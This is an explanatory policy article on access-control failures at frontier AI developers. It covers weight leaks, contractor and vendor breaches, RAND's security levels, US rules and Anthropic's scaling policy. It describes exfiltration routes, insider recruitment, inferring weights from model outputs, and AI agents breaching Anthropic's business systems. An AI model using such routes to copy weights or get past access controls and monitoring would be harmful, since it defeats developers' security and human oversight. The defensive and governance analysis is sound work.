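# Governance and policy responses to access-control failures at frontier AI developers

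## Who can reach a frontier model and what can leak

Access control at an AI developer is the set of rules and systems that determine who may use, see, copy or change a model, and that record what those people do. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict some of these to selected people and organisations, usually because the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. Those restrictions have failed repeatedly since 2023, several times through outside firms. In April 2026, for example, people without permission gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through a contractor. Governments have responded with laws, standards and orders, and developers have written their own security frameworks.

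The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 expert review of research on AI risk, lists seven levels of access to a model. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. At intermediate levels, users reach it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or adjust it with their own data while it stays on the company's machines. At the most open level, anyone can download it.

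### What can leak

The most valuable asset is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND, a US research organisation, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they embody everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power. RAND's five-step scale grades how well a developer protects them. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for the unauthorised copying of weights or data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, though people entitled to hold a copy had leaked weights before then. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported in November 2026 that intruders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to customers of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other firms.

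Unauthorised use of a restricted model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. Someone who obtains a login can query the model for as long as the login works, but receives only its answers. These queries go through an endpoint, the network address through which people use a hosted model without receiving its weights. Criminals resell stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking, and 林 cites Google researchers who put the cost to a victim at up to $100,000 a day.

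Developers also keep versions of their models without safeguards. Testers need these because a model that refuses a dangerous question may be either unable or unwilling to answer it. A "helpful-only" model, which has no refusal training, helps them tell which. The lack of refusal training also makes the model more dangerous if a malicious person gains access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tester who uses a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack.

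Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are and gain access to systems. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI noticed that someone was using its internal credentials without permission.

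Knowledge of internal systems can also leak, such as where a restricted model runs, how the company names its endpoints, or which requests its filters miss. A person can leave with this knowledge in their head. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A developer can't take knowledge back, so it has to change whatever the outsider now knows about.

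### Why a developer can close an endpoint but cannot recall a copy

When someone sends a request to an endpoint, the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The operator can check the account and screen both the question and the answer. If something goes wrong, it can close the account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model, and the change applies to every later request. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

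Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot close their account or log their requests. Hosting sites can take down public copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who has already saved the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the altered model at scale. A thief would also lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution.

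Closing an endpoint doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. Someone who used a restricted model to find a flaw in widely used software still knows about the flaw. Extensive access to a hosted model can also come close to having a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns with its answers. They note that deeper access to a model's internal signals might even let someone recover the weights.

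Stolen weights lose some of their advantage over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. If that gap holds, comparable abilities become freely available fairly soon after a theft. This limits what the theft adds in the long run, but not in the months before those abilities are available.

### Who holds access

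The first group with access to a frontier model is the developer's own employees. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. Any of them might misuse that access, or someone else might misuse it in their name. Security specialists call this the insider threat.

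A third party is any outside firm or person with access to a developer's models or systems. A contractor is a third party that does work for the developer, or an employee of a firm that does.

Data-labelling firms supply workers who write example answers and rate the model's answers. These workers need to see an unreleased model's output, usually through a web page, but do not need its weights. The labelling firm hires and dismisses them, so the developer may know little about who they are.

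Software vendors run the ordinary business systems, such as sales records, personnel files and office chat. They need no access to any model, but their products can still give an attacker a way in. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes an attack in October 2026 by Cathedral, an AI start-up. Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, then its AI agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts, Slack messages and contact details of some customers and partners. Anthropic said they did not reach source code or weights, but an attacker can still use chat messages and meeting transcripts to learn how a company works and whom to impersonate.

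Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models, often before release. The quality of their work depends on how much access the developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into "black-box" (send questions and read answers), "grey-box" (see some of the model's internal signals and retrain it on chosen data) and "white-box" (see and alter all the internals). More access lets evaluators find dangerous abilities that questioning alone would miss, but it also gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage much of this risk by letting evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

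Cloud providers own the machines that run the models they host. On Bedrock, AWS's service for using other companies' models, AWS copies a developer's model software into accounts that AWS owns and operates and that the developer cannot access, according to its *Data protection* page. The developer therefore depends on AWS to guard that copy, regardless of its own security.

Trusted partners are organisations that get early or restricted access to a model that is not generally available, for instance to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers find them. They need little access beyond the model's endpoint. The developer chooses the partner, which usually decides which of its employees log in and may also have contractors.

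The chain can be longer still and include companies that the customer may never have heard of. Fireworks AI, itself a supplier to other companies, was breached again on 24 October 2026 because attackers had got into a cloud provider it used. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they reached tens of thousands of files.

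### The steps of access control

Granting and ending access takes six steps. The failures in the table are typical ones, and hypothetical.

| Step | What happens | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The system establishes who, or which program, is asking | An intruder logs in with a stolen password and passes for its owner |
| Authorise | Someone decides whether that person may have this model or file | A worker gets in because their employer is on the list, though nobody approved the worker |
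| Limit | The system grants only what the task needs, for as long as it needs it | A labeller with one model to rate can open every other unreleased model |
| Log | The system records who did what and when | After a breach, investigators can't tell which files the intruder copied |
| Review | Someone reads the records and rechecks the permissions | Strange requests sit in the log for weeks |
| Revoke | Access ends when the need ends or when trouble starts | A former contractor's key still works |

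A mistake early in the sequence undermines the later steps. If ten workers share a login, the log records only the login, so a reviewer who spots something odd can't tell which worker to ask. Revoking the login also locks out all ten.

The third step follows the principle of least privilege. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies this principle to buildings and computing clusters as well as to software. It describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to what and how each person uses it, looking for anomalies and for access it can remove. For evaluators, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that companies in other industries already use with auditors: accounts that expire automatically, audit trails, and a separation of duties so that no one person controls a whole sensitive process.

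In the Cathedral case, Anthropic was better at detecting and shutting off the access than at preventing it. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. By then the agents had read a good deal. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing the full extent of what it had done, according to TechRadar. A company in that position needs its own logs because it can't rely on the intruder's account.

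In its first notice to customers, Fireworks AI reported no sign of access to their models or datasets. It expanded this account about a month later. According to 林, the company's remedies included replacing credentials, removing unnecessary privileges, and controlling and monitoring storage more closely. Most of these steps are in the table, but the company took them late.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

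A small illustrative calculation with an assumed leak rate shows why the number of access holders matters.

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking it over some period, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. One person keeps the access safe with probability 0.999. All *n* people do so with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

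1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 100 people this comes to about 10%, and for 1,000 people about 63%. Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 500 lowers it to 39%. Making each of the 1,000 people half as likely to leak has practically the same effect, so on these assumptions a developer can get a similar benefit from shortening the list or improving vetting.

Access holders share employers, software and sometimes passwords, so one failure can expose many of them together, which the independence assumption ignores. Suppose the 1,000 people work for ten firms of 100 each, and that each firm either keeps everyone's access safe or, with a 0.1% chance, loses all of it. The average number of leaked accounts is still one, but the chance of any leak drops to about 1%, and each leak exposes 100 accounts. A developer that saw no incidents for years under these conditions would learn very little about how bad the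 first one could be.

Shared suppliers also link developers' risks. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported that incidents at three companies involved a single testing firm, so the three companies' risks were not separate. Attackers look for the weakest access holder, try the next one if that fails, and use one stolen login to get others.

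### Three duties, binding and voluntary

If a worker at a labelling firm lends a friend the login to an unreleased model, access-control rules can apply in three ways.

The duty to secure concerns what the developer should have done beforehand, including whether the login should have worked from a stranger's computer or given access to that model at all. The duty to disclose concerns what the developer must do afterwards. A law may require the developer to report the incident to an authority, and must then define which events count and how soon the report is due. A definition that covers stolen weights may not cover a borrowed login. The duty to answer for third parties determines whether the developer is also responsible for the labelling firm's lapse. A common tool is the flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a supplier to meet the buyer's security duties and to pass them on to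 its own suppliers. An instrument can impose one of these duties without imposing the other two.

Instruments also differ in how binding they are. Statutes, regulations and government orders bind everyone they cover, and an authority can punish a breach. A contract binds the parties that signed it. Technical standards and the developers' own frameworks are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. Some instruments fall between binding and voluntary. Developers choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, but those that sign undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code leaves that word largely undefined, as Charnock and colleagues complain.

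A voluntary commitment also covers only the companies that make it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

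## Early leaks, voluntary promises and withdrawn federal rules, 2023 to May 2025

Between early 2023 and January 2024, Meta and the French company Mistral lost control of model weights they had meant to restrict, and OpenAI lost control of internal technical discussions. Between July 2023 and January 2025, the US government asked developers to promise to guard their weights, then required them to report how they did so, and finally tried to control the export of the weights.

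### Meta's LLaMA weights, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and companies could apply for a copy. Meta approved applicants case by case, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, a public, anonymous message board, so the leak became known almost at once. Nobody has publicly established who posted it. Torrents let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Within a week, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version of the model on a laptop.

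Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, defended how it had released the model, and sent takedown requests to some of the sites that carried it. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how it had assessed the risk beforehand. On 18 July 2023, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, more openly, offering the weights to anyone who accepted its licence.

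That release makes it hard to argue that the leak did great damage. But the access control was weak from the start, because every approved researcher received a complete copy and only the licence terms restrained them from posting it online.

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024.

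According to the newspaper, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said this was partly because of his warnings about security, but the company denied the connection.

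No contractor is known to have been involved. The case matters here mainly because the company alone decided whether the loss was serious enough to disclose, and it stayed silent.

### Mistral's early-access model, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model Mistral offered through an endpoint without releasing the weights. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, which he did not name.

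The file was a quantised copy, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision to make the file smaller. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2, and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark may help a developer work out which customer leaked a file, but it can't stop the file from spreading. Mistral did not press for removal, and Mensch instead suggested on Hugging Face that the uploader might credit the company.

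The Mistral leak is the clearest early example of a leak through a trusted partner. Mistral had chosen the customer, but the customer's employee had a copy of the model that could be shared outside the company.

### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

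Under that heading, the companies promised to limit access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it" and to run a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. They also promised to store and handle the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) highlights the commitments' explicit focus on frontier models. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, so it would not have been covered. Mistral had not signed, and OpenAI's intruder took discussions, not weights. None of the three incidents would therefore have clearly broken the third commitment, even if the companies had made it earlier. The commitment also had no separate rule for suppliers. A contractor's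 worker could be someone whose job requires access, and the companies made no promise about how they would vet such workers or what their contracts would require.

Outsiders had almost no way to check compliance. The Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies promised public reports on new models' abilities, limitations and safety tests, but the promise did not mention who could access the model weights. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its practices, but it would first have to discover that the company had broken a commitment. OpenAI made its commitments about three months after telling its staff about the forum intrusion, and a year before outsiders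 learned of it.

The next round of promises came at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories this time included Mistral and companies from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories repeated the American wording on cybersecurity, insider threats and unreleased weights almost exactly, but left out the explanation of job functions and secure environments. More organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an extended list on 7 February 2025.

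The Seoul commitments added a promise by each organisation to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to explain how it would keep severe risks within limits it had set. The measures to be explained included "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Outsiders could therefore check whether a company had published a framework and whether it dealt with the weights.

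The commitments gave governments no right to inspect companies to check whether they followed their frameworks. Signatories could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They promised to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published description of a security system can help an attacker. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the expert report for the summit, welcomed the commitments but said, according to Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

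### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

By then the US already had a binding measure, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (*EO 14110*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could also be used for dangerous purposes. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence.

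Companies had to report on three matters, and to keep the reports going over time:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated threats
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm

Mentioning ownership and possession separately is useful for third-party risk, because a developer that answered fully would have told the government about any copy that a cloud provider held for it.

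The order required companies only to report and set no minimum standard for protecting weights, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. The order also set no deadline for reporting a theft. An ongoing duty to report who possessed the weights might have required a company to disclose a stolen copy in a later report, but the order left that open to interpretation. The reports went to the government, so the public might not have learned of a leak.

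Until Commerce defined its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common rule of thumb estimates the training computation of a language model as six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in training. For the largest LLaMA model, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

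6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

That is about 1/180 of the general threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order covered plans and intentions because it was aimed at the next generation of models.

Belfield saw the reporting duty as a first step. He proposed that governments turn the reported protections into stricter, codified requirements as models became more capable, and make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. He argued that such requirements were already needed because, by his account, no company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders.

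In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, later described the reports as something the Biden administration had "previously required". The Defense Production Act was still in force, so a president could have reinstated the requirement, but no standing instruction required developers to tell the government how they protected their weights.

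### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before the change of president, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and model weights. According to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, it would have been the first export control on model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS justified the control with intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks, according to the text reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

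According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would refuse a licence by default if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan.

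The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres that used US-controlled chips. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold rose as open models improved. Requiring a licence for those closed models would have protected very little, because a foreign buyer could download an equivalent.

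Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. The rule waived the licence requirement for permanent regular employees of companies from the 19 listed places. Export law counts some long-term contract staff as permanent employees, but the waiver might not have covered a foreign citizen sent in briefly by an outside firm. A developer would have needed to check whether it needed a licence before giving such a worker access to the weights.

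#### The security conditions

Companies from the listed places could keep controlled weights in most other countries without a licence, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo such as China. The storage site had to meet security conditions, due to apply from 15 January 2026. The same conditions applied to operators that wanted BIS's advance approval to receive advanced chips for data centres abroad. They were far more specific than anything in the voluntary commitments:

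- An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the site met the US government's security controls for its most sensitive unclassified systems, and BIS could see the result.
- The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and run a programme against insider threats.
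- The operator had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, and cap how fast data could leave through it.

The last condition came with a test. If data could leave an interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, closely reviewed set of functions. Take a hypothetical model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, so the dividing line is

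10¹² ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

An ordinary home internet connection is much faster than that. A developer would probably have had to restrict many of its internal tools, which was presumably the purpose.

BIS also required a chip owner that could not certify every condition itself to name the other organisations involved in its operations and supply signed assurances from them. This resembles a flow-down clause, except that the government, not the buyer, demanded the signatures. BIS warned cloud providers to ask foreign customers about their export plans before helping them train a controlled model.

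The rule had two large gaps. It did not restrict use of a model through an endpoint, so it would not have addressed borrowed logins. Its security conditions applied only to exports and data centres abroad, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States and sought no approval for foreign sites would have had no duty to meet them. The conditions gave operators 30 days to report chips stolen or tampered with in transit, but set no equivalent deadline for stolen weights. Operators did have to notify BIS if they failed to meet any requirement.

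#### The abandonment in May 2025

Some lawyers expected the policy to survive the change of administration. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after Trump's inauguration, advised companies to start preparing because the concerns behind the rule would still motivate his officials.

On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". These objections apply more to the rule's limits on chips than to its security conditions for weights, which the announcement did not mention. BIS promised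 a replacement, and the measures it announced the same day all concerned chips.

A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, though lawyers often describe it as rescinded. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. It also concludes that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury thought this left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. As of mid-2026, BIS planned to complete the repeal by the end of that September, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

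### Federal law in mid-2025

By the summer of 2025, no federal rule in active use required a frontier developer to secure its weights, report their theft, or take responsibility for a contractor's security. The July 2023 commitments had not expired, since the companies had said they intended to keep them until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, but compliance with them was as hard to check as before.

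General law still covered parts of the problem. Prosecutors could bring charges for trade-secret theft, as they did in March 2024 against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of taking files about the company's AI data centres. Companies listed on a US stock exchange had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors. This rule applied to Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held. BIS also kept its older power to notify a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, and it used this power in June 2026 to restrict access to an AI model.

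These laws dealt with thieves, investors and foreign recipients. If another intruder had copied technical discussions from OpenAI's forum in June 2025, the company could have told its staff and board but not the public, as it did in 2023.

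## Security levels and the developers' own frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Without a federal rule, developers set their own security standards. By mid-2025, several had published frameworks naming the model capabilities that would require them to tighten security. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe some of that security using RAND's five-level scale, so what they have promised depends on what each level requires.

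### How RAND built its scale

RAND published the scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Most of the others came from national security agencies and the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. One co-author, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers and has a web page promoting the report.

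RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then listed 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. For each class, experts scored every route from 1 to 5 according to how likely the most capable attackers in that class were to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route that the measure blocks.

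The scores summarize opinion, since many experts gave comments or ranges instead of numbers. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about governments, so the lower levels have firmer support than the upper ones. Some thought the measures for the third level would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

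Some of the 38 routes avoid the developer's main defences. An intruder might find a second, less protected copy of the weights, or go through a supplier. RAND took its examples from outside AI. In 2022 attackers entered Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there gained access to 366 companies. In another case, attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of US government personnel records.

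Attackers can also recruit people without revealing who they work for. RAND points out that a foreign agent could approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and present the theft as a way to slow it down.

Each level in the table includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some measures on people and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Least privilege; no shared accounts |
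| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A security review of every new supplier; frequent removal of unneeded permissions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks on all employees; suppliers with access to sensitive material match the developer's security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors |
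| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access; software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. It would need new hardware, and probably help from national security agencies.

### What RAND asks about insiders and outside firms

Protection against insiders begins at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, because SL2 measures do not address them.

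The main defence at SL3 is that nobody, however senior, can simply read the weights. Authorised staff work through an interface that makes copying difficult. One version caps the amount of data that can leave. In RAND's example, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 people have such an account. Copying a model of 1,000 gigabytes through one account would take

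1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per month = 1,000 months

or about 83 years. All 50 accounts together could do it in 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a copy a tenth of the size or smaller, and at a tenth the 50 accounts would need only two months. The quota is therefore a good defence against one dishonest researcher, but a poor one against an intruder who has taken over many accounts. RAND separately suggests capping the total output at 1% of the model's size per year, which would be much stricter than these quotas.

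RAND also limits the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may use the capped interface, 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Employees with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months.

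SL3 has two rules for outside firms. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and the developer must confirm that a supplier is as secure as the developer if the supplier's staff, code or services could reach sensitive material. A data-labelling firm that handles an unreleased model's answers would probably fall under the second rule. RAND does not specify how the developer should check a supplier's security, or whether the supplier must impose the same duty on its own subcontractors.

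The first rule would have prevented the Mistral leak of January 2024, because the customer would never have held a copy. The rule is harder to apply to cloud hosting. RAND accepts cloud storage at SL3 if the weights are kept on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other organisation shares. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4.

### Misuse without theft

RAND limited the scale to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It treated misuse of a legitimate endpoint as a separate problem, so a developer could reach a high level even while a stranger used a restricted model through a contractor's borrowed login. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum is also outside the scale's main subject, because the intruder took design details rather than weights. RAND left out design details partly because many more people need to know them, which makes them harder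 to protect.

Some of RAND's measures would still help against the use of a borrowed login. SL1 prohibits sharing accounts. SL3 limits how fast one set of credentials can query the model and calls for monitoring of unusual or dangerous requests. But a stranger who asks a normal number of harmless-looking questions might go unnoticed.

One SL3 measure conflicts with outside testing. For sufficiently capable models, RAND recommends against any separate endpoint that avoids the usual monitoring and limits. Outside evaluators sometimes need such an endpoint, and a developer that followed RAND's recommendation exactly would struggle to provide one.

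RAND described the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It did not decide which models need which level. Developers decide that in their own frameworks.

### Anthropic's policy before version 3.0

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

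Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard for model weights and was first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance because it expected its next models to be more likely to need them.

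Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before that release, and changed which insiders ASL-3 security must protect against. According to Anthropic's record of past versions, the policy had until then explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised footnote exempted all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, which seems to understate the change, since RAND's experts had broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk and deserved significant effort.

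In October 2024, before it introduced the exemption, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, including limits on employees' access to the weights. Employees would get only temporary access, after giving a reason, confirming the request with a hardware device and getting approval. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders. These controls would make theft harder for an insider, but after version 2.2 Anthropic could meet its own standard even if a sophisticated insider stole the weights.

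### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy also dropped the central promise of the old one. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

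The clearest example concerns chemical and biological weapons. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects to satisfy its recommendation for the industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For its own models of this kind, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers. The difference matters for insider threats because SL4 includes all of SL3's insider protections, while ASL-3 in version 2.2 did not require protection against sophisticated insiders.

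The highest threshold concerns AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach it prevent employees and contractors, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic itself plans to research defences against the best-resourced attackers and to keep logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. It publishes these goals in a "roadmap" and grades itself on them, but says they are not hard commitments.

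Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay development and deployment. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the highest threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

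The policy covers trusted partners mainly through ASL-3's access controls for users whom Anthropic exempts from some of its filters. In the 2024 plan, Anthropic intended to judge these partners by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, also reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Neither provision sets terms for a partner's own contractors.

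#### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, receive the report afterwards. They must also approve it if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

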